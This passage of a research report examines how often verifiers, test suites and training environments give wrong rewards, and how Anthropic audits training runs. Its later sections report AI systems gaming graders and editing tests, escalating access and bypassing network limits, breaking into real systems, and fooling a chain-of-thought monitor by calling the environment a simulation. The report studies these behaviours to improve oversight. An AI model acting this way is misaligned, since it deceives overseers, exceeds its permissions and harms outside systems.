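When the reference is 10,000, the right-hand side is exactly 1. The checker accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The 16.0% is therefore the share of test answers that were at least 10,000. On a training set whose answers are all whole numbers below 10,000, the same checker would make no such errors.

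A mirror test covers only the kinds of wrong answer that someone thought to try. It can also make a checker that crashes look better than it is, because a checker that returns no verdict can't accept a wrong answer. Xin therefore counts missing verdicts separately.

### Differences between languages

Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, a study from August 2026, looked at whether a checker treats languages equally. Three models answered 80 school mathematics problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, eight times each. A strict checker required the final answer to match the reference exactly. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of a more careful program that first converts digits, units and percentages to a common form. The strict checker refused these shares of the correct answers:

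| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Japanese was the worst language for Qwen3-8B, but English was the worst for the other two models, so Japanese itself was not the problem. Qwen3-8B often put its Japanese answers in angle brackets, which accounted for 307 of its 308 wrongly rejected answers in that language. In English, the other two models often put formatting marks around the number. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B for a bare number on a smaller set of problems, the difference between languages almost disappeared.

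Zhou and colleagues had also tested the strict checker on a fixed set of rewritten answers, using the same kinds of rewrite in every language. The checker's error rate was about 71% in all three languages. This test could not reveal the bias that appeared with real models, because that bias came from how the models themselves wrote their answers.

The study reports no false positives, but its design could not have found any, because an answer that exactly matches the reference will still match after the careful program has converted both. The researchers chose exact matching to make formatting errors visible, and it is stricter than most checkers that developers use for training. The 64.2% is therefore better read as a warning about how much error a single habit can cause than as a typical error rate.

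### When the reference answer is wrong

All of these tests rely on the reference answer being right. When it is wrong, even a checker that compares answers perfectly will reject a correct answer and reward one that matches the faulty reference.

A low-effort way to look for wrong reference answers is to have several models answer each question and flag those where nearly all of them disagree with the answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of statistical reasoning, flagged every multiple-choice question on which at most one model matched the key, then checked the flagged questions by hand. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none among 48 questions from two other exams. This method misses a wrong key if several models make the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

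Published error rates for reference labels are high, but they measure different things. Gupta and Joshi list errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which mark individual steps of mathematical solutions. They also describe an experiment in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) that used a model's supposedly wrong answers as wrong labels. A check found that 16.4% of those answers were correct and had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed. None of these figures measures the share of wrong final answers in a mathematics training set. Xu and colleagues' re-check found three questions with wrong references, but its models compared responses with the reference, so they would probably have missed most such errors.

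Experts have done the most thorough re-checks on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions introduced by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) in *Humanity's Last Exam*. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, examined the biology and chemistry questions using human and AI review and concluded that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the benchmark's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The benchmark's team then checked questions in this area itself and found that 18% were disputed, or 25% if one expert's dissent was enough. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how many experts had to object.

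In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-checked the whole HLE benchmark. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several leading models attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised questions make up 46% of the benchmark, but this is not the share of wrong answers, because some revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer.

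The models' scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the text-only questions (9.95 / 38.0). The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the wording or the answer that the team could fix, and some of the uncertain ones are presumably wrong too.

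One of the corrected questions concerned speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question asked how often the second model accepts a token if the two models are identical. The original reference answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that the two models' calculations may use different routines on the graphics chip, which give slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, as the algorithm implies. A checker using the original answer would have rejected the correct one and rewarded a policy for confusing the algorithm with its implementation.

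These rates are probably much higher than in an ordinary training set, because the benchmark's developers kept questions that leading models had failed. Suppose that 3% of submitted questions have wrong answer keys and that models correctly answer 90% of the rest. If developers discard every question where the models' answer matches the key, about 10 questions with correct keys remain for every 3 with wrong ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 3% to nearly a quarter. This can also happen when developers select hard problems for reinforcement learning by removing those that a model already solves.

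### Is exact matching hard to game?

Developers chose answer checkers partly because they expected these to be hard for policies to exploit. Gupta and Joshi note that the paper on PRIME, a 2025 training method, calls exact matching unhackable. They also note that an earlier survey describes automatically checked rewards as having effectively eliminated reward hacking.

The audits partly support this view. When the reference answer is right, a rule-based checker is much more likely to reject a correct answer than to reward a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Huang and colleagues' precision figures support the same conclusion. Flattery doesn't affect a text comparison, and the meaningless symbols that fool some model judges don't match the reference answer.

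Auditors can look for specific causes of wrongly accepted answers. A loose numerical tolerance accepts near misses, and an incorrect answer key rewards answers that repeat its error. These audits also count any correct final answer as correct, however the policy reached it. A policy that guesses at random on four-option multiple-choice questions will be right about a quarter of the time, and comparing final answers cannot distinguish those guesses from valid reasoning. Developers can recover many wrongly rejected answers by having a model judge review the rejections, but the judge will also accept some wrong answers, and the policy may learn to trigger those errors.

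## Re-grading code rewards with stronger tests and expert reviewers

A test suite grades code by running it, so two correct programs can both pass even if they look completely different. This avoids most of the trouble answer checkers have with equivalent forms. But tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive, and the people who write them often have one solution in mind.

Much of the evidence about how often tests are wrong comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software, and its successors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how SWE-bench works. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or a request) that the developers of one of 12 Python projects had already resolved by changing the code. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, then writes its own change,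 called a patch. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in a set the model never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the rest already passed and should still pass.

### Tests that miss errors and tests that reject good work

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a test that misses an error. The task was to change how Django, a web framework, hands a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, although they would fail on a password stored as a number. This test did run the changed code. In other cases no test runs it, which is easier to detect because a program can list the lines that never ran.

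Tests can also reject correct work. In one task, the official fix to a tool called pylint added a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, but the tests import the function under that name, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another task, the tests check all three problems that the original pull request fixed in a mathematics library, but the task description covers only one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* adds that the software environment can be hard to set up reliably, which can make tests fail whatever the patch does.

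The same test suite can reject a correct patch because of a function's name and accept an incorrect one because no test covers an unusual input.

### Expert audits of SWE-bench

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published a second audit of 138 tasks (27.6% of the 500) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked any fault they reported.

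They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks the tests required specific implementation details, and in 26 they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults. In its summary, OpenAI attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct work, but only the first two categories clearly fit that description, and they account for 54.3% of the tasks.

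These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, so at least about 16% of it is faulty if the reviewers were right. That is well above the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI estimated earlier in *SWE-bench Verified*. The audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 tasks are faulty. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to them, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a good model often failed, and impossible tasks are common among those. This selection would also miss many tasks whose tests are too lenient, because o3 would probably have passed every time if the tests accepted almost anything.

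GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered nearly unsolvable. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled the parameter from Django's release notes in its reasoning. In training, a test like this would reward a policy for remembering the official fix and give no reward to an equally good patch from a policy that didn't remember it.

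OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in much the same way, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of the public tasks, which OpenAI summarises as about 30%.

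These figures are also minimums, since nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth. The two reviews were not entirely independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view of each task. The largest disagreement was over tests that check too little and so reward wrong code, which the engineers selected as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

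*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of all the tasks. It estimates that 15–24% are unsolvable because their issues are ambiguous or their tests are too specific. OpenAI's definition of a broken task was broader and included lenient tests, which may explain its higher figure.

### From faulty tasks to wrong verdicts

The share of faulty tasks differs from the share of wrong rewards (see the first section). In May 2026 the startup Datacurve estimated the share of wrong verdicts directly. It drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a model judge to decide whether each patch solved the problem.

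According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Both figures must be shares of all attempts, because they add up to about a third, which is the share of all verdicts that Datacurve said were wrong. If they were false positive and false negative rates, the share of wrong verdicts would be between 8.5% and 24%. Datacurve itself gives 8% and 25%, which also add up to about a third.

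The conditional rates are therefore higher. Suppose that half of 1,000 attempts passed the tests:

| | Patch correct | Patch wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 415 | 85 |
| Failed the tests | 240 | 260 |

The false positive rate would then be 25% (85 of 345 wrong patches) and the false negative rate 37% (240 of 655 correct ones). If passing had earned a reward, 17% of the rewards would have gone to wrong patches.

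These numbers are uncertain. The 900 attempts came from only 30 tasks, and any mistake by the model judge counts as a mistake by the tests. Datacurve also had a commercial reason to find fault with SWE-bench Pro, since it was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. It reported error shares of only 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, submitted all 113 of DeepSWE's reference solutions to the benchmark's grader. Four failed, and failed again when Kim ran them separately. The cause could be a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in the software environment. In Kim's first run, all 113 solutions had failed because Kim's machine was missing a plugin, so an auditor also has to rule out faults in the audit.

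Datacurve also found a problem that better tests would not solve. The SWE-bench Pro environments contained each project's full history, including the official fix. Two Claude models looked up the fix and copied it in more than 12% of their attempts, which accounted for about 18% of one model's passes and 25% of the other's. The copied code is correct, so an auditor who reads only the final patch would approve it. The auditor has to read the whole rollout to see that the model didn't do the intended task.

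### Stronger tests

Another way to audit test suites is to write more tests and rerun the accepted patches. The SWE-ABS system, by Yu and colleagues, uses language models to write tests for the code around the official fix, loosens those that depend on the fix's details, and adds tests that catch deliberately faulty variants. It strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. SWE-ABS also strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Pro, so tasks harder for models do not seem to come with better tests.

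If every rejection was right, about a fifth of the original passes were undeserved. However, the new tests rely on the official fix, and a patch can behave differently from that fix without being wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used generated tests to find accepted patches that behaved differently from the official fixes, and classed 28.6% of these suspicious patches as certainly incorrect. The rest were not necessarily correct, since some task descriptions were too vague to judge the patches against.

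Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, re-checked the verdicts of SWE-ABS on 90 Django patches that had passed the original tests. SWE-ABS had rejected 60 of them and accepted 30. AI agents applied a set of written rules, each of the three researchers checked a third of the patches, and Shen made the final decisions. A language model then judged whether the issue actually required the behaviour that each failing test checked. The 60 rejected patches divided as follows:

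| Result of the re-check | Patches |
|---|---|
| Correct after all | 8 |
| Wrong, and the issue requires the tested behaviour | 6 |
| Wrong, but the issue may not require the tested behaviour | 32 |
| Wrong, and it is unclear what the issue requires | 14 |

Only a tenth of the rejections concerned something the issue clearly asked for. Shen and colleagues report that SWE-ABS rejects 16.7% of all Django patches that pass the original tests. The proportions in the table suggest that about 2% of these passing patches deserve rejection if the designers want only what the issue requires, or about 14% if they want behaviour that matches the official fix. A single model classified the rejections after the main results were known, so the split is tentative.

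The numeric password illustrates the difficulty. In Yu and colleagues' summary, the issue is a request for Django to pass the password in a new way, and it doesn't mention numbers. A maintainer would want the conversion, but someone who gave a model only the issue might accept a patch without it.

The re-check also found that three of the 30 accepted patches were wrong. Mistaken acceptances could matter more than mistaken rejections, because accepted patches are five times as common as rejected ones. If 10% of all accepted patches were wrong, they would add about 8 percentage points to the share of undeserved passes. Three cases are too few to rely on, though, and they came only from tasks whose tests SWE-ABS had strengthened.

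Reviewing the code does not yet replace these tests. In the main part of the experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the same patches without seeing the official fix or the stronger tests, though it could run the code and write its own tests. At high effort, it accepted 25 of the 55 patches that Shen and colleagues finally labelled wrong and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. Some of those 25 acceptances may have been reasonable, given the doubts about what the issues required.

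### What maintainers reject

Project maintainers are in some ways the natural judges of a patch, since they decide what goes into the software. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches by five AI models released between 2024 and 2025. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They reviewed 296 patches by models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 of the original human patches.

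For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that had been merged into the projects years before, and would have merged only 68% of them. A rejection therefore doesn't always mean that the model or the tests were at fault, so METR divided the merge rates for the models' patches by 0.68.

It concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after this adjustment. Its averages suggest a slightly lower figure of about 45%. The models passed the tests in 56% of their attempts, and the unadjusted merge rate was about 21%. Maintainers therefore accepted about 37% of the passing patches, which the adjustment raises to about 55%. But the adjustment is uncertain because it uses the 68% acceptance rate for only 47 human patches. If the true rate for human patches is between 55% and 81%, maintainers would reject between about a third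 and a little over half of the passing patches after adjustment.

Dividing by 0.68 is a version of the Rogan–Gladen correction that assumes maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they sometimes do, the share of bad patches among those that passed is higher than the adjusted estimate.

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. In the first two cases, the tests missed a fault in the software's behavior. In the third, the reward is wrong only if the designers wanted code that a project would accept, rather than code that works. The mix of reasons also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't do what the issue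 asked. On many tasks where earlier models had failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus wrote patches whose only problem was quality.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The maintainers thought the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of tasks are faulty, because a test that can reject correct work may not have done so in the few patches a maintainer reads, and one case in 27 is consistent with a true rate of nearly 20%.

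The review differed from normal practice in other ways. Maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The models had one attempt each, while human developers normally revise a patch after feedback. METR claims only that passing the tests did not show that the models had written acceptable patches, not that they were incapable of doing so.

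### Training on weak and strong tests

These audits all covered finished models. Zhang's experiment, published in July 2026 and mentioned earlier for its clustered errors, tracked a known set of test faults through training. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing them in writing before the relevant data existed.

The training tasks were 250 short Python exercises from MBPP, a collection with about three tests per exercise. A related project, MBPP+, provides about 105 automatically generated tests for each. Zhang trained a small Qwen coding model with GRPO in ten runs of 400 steps each. Five runs used the original tests as the grader and five used the MBPP+ tests, with everything else the same.

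Before training began, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 solutions to each exercise and calculated

leakiness = share of solutions passing the original tests that fail the extra tests

This check predicted well which exercises would produce disputed rewards. During training on the original tests, the share of an exercise's rewards that went to programs failing the extra tests had a rank correlation of 0.80 with its leakiness. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures put the exercises in the same order. Adjusting for the difficulty of the exercises barely changed the result, and the correlations for two other small models were 0.81 and 0.70. On the flagged exercises, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. The problem was so concentrated that repairing the tests for 18 exercises would have removed about half of the disputed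 rewards.

Overall, about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these failures rather than assume they were false positives, after two smaller checks had turned up unreliable verdicts. In the first, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on peculiarities of the tests. In the second, 6 of 20 programs labelled as wrong turned out to be correct.

The full re-check found that 1,342 of the programs were truly wrong, which is the 47.6% mentioned earlier. Faults in the extra tests or the way they ran caused most of the remaining cases. Some tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the exercise didn't allow, or required a convention that the exercise hadn't specified, and some programs hit a time or memory limit. Zhang's first set of rules had put the truly wrong share at 68.8%. It fell to 59.9% and then to 47.6% as Zhang identified more faults in the extra tests.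 The rules could only lower the figure, so correcting for any fault that Zhang missed would lower it further.

So about 7% of the rewards given were wrong, roughly half the 15% that a developer would have estimated by treating the larger suite as the truth. When each exercise counts equally, an average of 81% of its disputed programs were truly wrong, which means that a few exercises with bad extra tests produced many of the false alarms. The extra tests also had gaps. In the runs that used them as the grader, 1.4% of rewards went to programs that failed the original tests.

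Zhang then compared the trained models on exercises they had not seen. The models trained on the original tests had collected 8.4 percentage points more reward in training, but they ended only 0.20 points behind the others, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points was acceptable, which was a generous margin because training improved the models by only about 2 to 3 points. Zhang also used the extra tests to score this comparison, so any faults in them could affect the result.

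The wrong rewards did not become more common either. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no detectable trend. Zhang repeated the training for 800 steps with the two other models, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model, and again found no increase. This is fairly strong evidence for the DeepSeek model, but the test would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points for the Llama model.

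One likely reason is that the policy had little to learn from these errors. The untrained models already made the same mistakes on most of the exercises where wrong programs kept earning reward. When a group contained both a correct program and a wrong one that passed, GRPO gave them the same advantage, so training did not favour the wrong one. For training to favour only wrong programs, every passing program in the group had to fail the extra tests, which happened in about 12% of the groups with a passing program. Zhang also searched the disputed programs for signs of reward hacking and found none, only what looked like honest attempts with bugs.

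These results may not carry over to frontier training. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the programs were short, and the longer runs used the same 250 exercises. A more capable policy working on a large codebase has many more ways to find what the tests miss.

Re-grading may also become harder as policies improve. In an exploratory follow-up, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated a randomly chosen correct program above a wrong one about 89% of the time when a small model had written the programs, but only 62% of the time when it had written them itself (guessing would give 50%). Another model did no better on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs, so the drop was probably because they were harder to judge, not just because of bias toward its own code.

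### What carries over to private training environments

Developers can turn pull requests into training tasks the same way researchers turn them into benchmarks, and some have done so publicly. Zhang cites an audit of R2E-Gym, a public collection of coding tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the share of tasks accepting a wrong patch was close to the 28.5% reported earlier for SWE-bench Verified. Private environments built from pull requests probably have similar faults unless someone has repaired them, because the faults come from how people write tests for their own changes.

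These errors could be more or less common in training sets than in benchmarks. Three engineers reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified, and doing the same for a training set of tens of thousands of tasks would be very expensive. But a developer sees far more rollouts of each task than a benchmark's designers do, and can repair or discard the tasks that produce odd results. Benchmark audits don't show which of these differences matters more.

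They also give the most attention to faults that may do the least harm in training. If a test is so specific that no rollout ever passes it, the task provides no training signal under GRPO, which wastes computing power but doesn't teach the policy anything wrong. A test that is too lenient rewards bad code every time the policy writes it. OpenAI's February 2026 audit mostly found overly specific tests, so its 59.4% is a particularly poor guide to how many rewards are undeserved.

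A developer can run both of the less labor-intensive checks described here on private environments. Submitting every reference solution to its own grader finds some broken tasks without using a model, and sampling solutions from the starting policy shows where lenient tests are likely to reward wrong code. Outsiders without access to the tasks can't run either check and have to rely on what companies publish about their environments.

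## Auditing training runs at AI companies

Staff at an AI company can run checks that outsiders can't, because they have the environments, the graders and the rollouts. They also have far more rollouts than people could read, so they need automated tools to select which ones to read. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this. Anthropic published it on 31 August 2026, a month after reporting that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

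### From review to repair

An audit of a training run starts before training, when people or language models read each environment's task and grader, check that the task can be solved, and look for ways to earn the reward without solving it. This review can catch a missing file or a test that accepts an empty answer. It is less likely to catch a shortcut that only a stronger policy would find, or a fault that appears only when thousands of copies of the environment run at once.

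During training, other tools scan the rollouts. A classifier scores each rollout for a specified behaviour, such as editing the tests. Another model summarises each rollout and rates how worrying the summary is. This can reveal behaviour nobody thought to specify, but only if the summary includes the relevant detail. Both tools are designed to detect suspicious behaviour, so they will usually miss honest attempts that are wrong. The wrongly rewarded programs in Zhang's experiment seemed to be honest attempts.

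People then check each flag, and the owner of a flawed environment repairs it or removes it from the training mix. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed and the review before training removes 60 of them. The scan flags 30 of the remaining 40, but also 45 of the 900 sound environments, so 60% of the flags are false alarms. Someone who has just dismissed a dozen false alarms may well dismiss a correct flag too. If people wrongly dismiss a fifth of the correct flags, 16 flawed environments stay in training, including 10 that the scan missed. If they dismiss half, 25 stay.

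Repairing an environment affects only future rewards. The policy keeps what it learned from earlier rewards unless the developer restores a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the problem began.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February 2026, Anthropic returned to an earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, discarding three days of reinforcement learning. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic believes the habit spread from environments whose prompts did mention one, where such notes would probably have attracted less attention. The model was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. This was an exploitable error, because the policy could add as many caveats as the grader would reward. Anthropic changed the environments before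 resuming training, since otherwise the policy might have learned the same habits again.

Anthropic had been building tools to monitor training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it did not detect until late in training. By spring 2026 a handful of classifiers had grown into an automated review of all environments before and during each run. But Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one that was flagged.

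In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software while the environments' owners tested and fixed their own environments, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before entering another run. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Since these environments were already in the mix, earlier checks had either missed the faults or failed to get them repaired.

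Anthropic acknowledges that flawed environments still got into training. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept faulty environments in training longer. Anthropic doesn't say how many correct flags were dismissed, but it is tightening the criteria for dismissing flags.

After the cybersecurity incidents, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to detect attempts to escape them. It adapted the classifier so that training would not encourage the policy to evade detection. If a flag lowered the reward, training would favour rollouts that avoided the flag, including any that misbehaved in ways the classifier couldn't recognise. The number of flags would then fall whether or not the behaviour had improved.

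Anthropic says defective environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, which gives it a reason to repair them even when they produce few wrong rewards. It trained a model on 80 hackable environments to test their effects.

### Why 10% of environments is not 10% of rewards

The earlier distinction between faulty tasks and wrong rewards applies to environments too. Suppose a run has 1,000 environments with 1,000 rollouts in each. Auditors flag 100 environments, of which 50 are unsolvable and 50 are hackable, and the other 900 have perfect graders:

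| Environments | Rewards given | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 900 sound | 360,000 | 0 |
| 50 unsolvable | 0 | 0 |
| 50 hackable, before the policy learns the hacks | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 hackable, after it learns them | 47,500 | 45,000 |

Wrong rewards make up about 0.3% of all rewards before the policy learns the hacks and 11% afterwards. Auditors would flag 10% of the environments in both cases.

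In real training runs, developers sample some environments much more often than others, and graders in unflagged environments also make mistakes. "Environment" can mean one task or a collection of thousands that share tools and a grader, so a flag on a large collection might concern a handful of its tasks or all of them.

Anthropic could better estimate the share of rewards that were wrong by counting the rewards from each flagged environment and re-checking a random sample of them. It would also need to re-check a sample from the unflagged environments, for the same reason that auditors need to check rollouts a monitor has not flagged.

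### Several hundred thousand training rollouts

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, gives rates per training episode (or rollout). Staff sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process. Tools based on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised parts of long transcripts, then summarised those summaries. The tools rated each final summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

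| Behaviour | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|
| Tried to get around network restrictions | about 0.05% |
| Succeeded in getting around them | about 0.01% |
| Escalated its access when blocked | about 0.2% |

In the network cases, models reached the internet to download data that gave them a shortcut through the task. Escalation included getting to a command line from a restricted graphical interface, injecting commands through a tool's inputs, and recovering deliberately hidden information. Instructions to avoid this kind of behaviour did not always work.

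Mistakes in detection matter much more here than sampling error, as they do in any audit of rare errors. If the sample contained 300,000 episodes, 0.01% would be 30 successes, and sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 0.006% and 0.014%. But a tool that wrongly flagged one episode in 2,000 could produce a rate of 0.05% with no real cases, so it is important that people also read transcripts.

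None of these figures measures the share of rewards that were wrong, because they cover only a few kinds of shortcut and the denominator includes every episode, even those where internet access would have been useless. According to the system card, though, the network shortcuts were rare even in settings where they could have helped. Anthropic also saw the model delete failing tests, invent missing input data and cite sources it had not consulted, but gives no rates for these behaviors, some of which could easily have earned undeserved rewards.

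It is also unclear how many of the successful shortcuts earned a reward. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic* asked whether Anthropic had kept the weight updates that resulted from these shortcuts. One pointed out that a developer who discovers a problem late can't simply undo the old updates, because later ones build on them. The February rollback dealt with the reviewer notes and the disclaimers, so it doesn't settle the question.

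A rate of 0.01% can still matter in a long training run. In 10 million episodes it would mean 1,000 successes, and they might be concentrated in a few environments where the shortcut works every time.

### Faults that the rollouts don't show

Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts or answers. The company tries to keep this reasoning out of the reward calculation, because rewarding or penalising it could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for repeating the mistake. One technical error exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function, and went unnoticed long enough to affect Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 too. For the later models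 Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Webull reports that Anthropic estimated the leak at 2.7% of episodes or more and hopes new controls will bring it below 0.1%.

These percentages are not error rates for the grades, because a grader that could see the reasoning may often have given the same reward without it. Anthropic traced the leak to several misconfigurations in its software. Reading rollouts would not have revealed it, because a rollout can look the same whether or not its reasoning reached the grader. A developer could instead check for this kind of leak by planting a unique phrase in the reasoning and searching the grader's input for it.

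Another fault was in the training data. According to Webull, a bug caused Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours that it was only supposed to learn to flag. Anthropic caught and fixed this during training. In both cases, the grader could have been working correctly while the software around it gave it the wrong input or misused the result.

### A search that missed an incident

Even a good monitor can't find problems in transcripts it never receives. Anthropic learned this from incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which took place outside training and did not involve grading errors. An outside partner had built the evaluations, in which Claude models had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computer. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and they broke into real systems.

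Anthropic looked for such cases in roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the results on 30 July. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find relevant transcripts, and the agent had missed a set from evaluations that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

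Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning environments. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

It is reassuring that the scan found all four known incidents again, but four is a small number. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, since they all came from the same partner's evaluations, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the scan. Because the scan looked for internet access, it doesn't measure how many training rewards were wrong, despite its enormous size.

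The quality of the second reading also matters. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, would have caught the original incidents. They would have missed the one in which Mythos 5 published malicious software to a public repository. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

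A monitor in training could fail the same way if a policy's reasoning presented a shortcut as legitimate. Showing the monitor less of the reasoning might help. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to interpret individual tool outputs from the incident as signs of a real system when Anthropic left out the earlier context.

Investigators of another incident had similar trouble with model reviewers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research later examined about 1,300 very long transcripts. Mint Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol agents helping with the analysis repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

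Anthropic's assessment also used training rollouts to look for the cause of the behaviour. It found examples of biased reasoning, but they did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Checking for such a trend is a useful test of what a policy is learning, but not of whether the rewards are right, because errors can also persist at a steady rate, as they did in Zhang's runs.

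### Outside reviews and other developers

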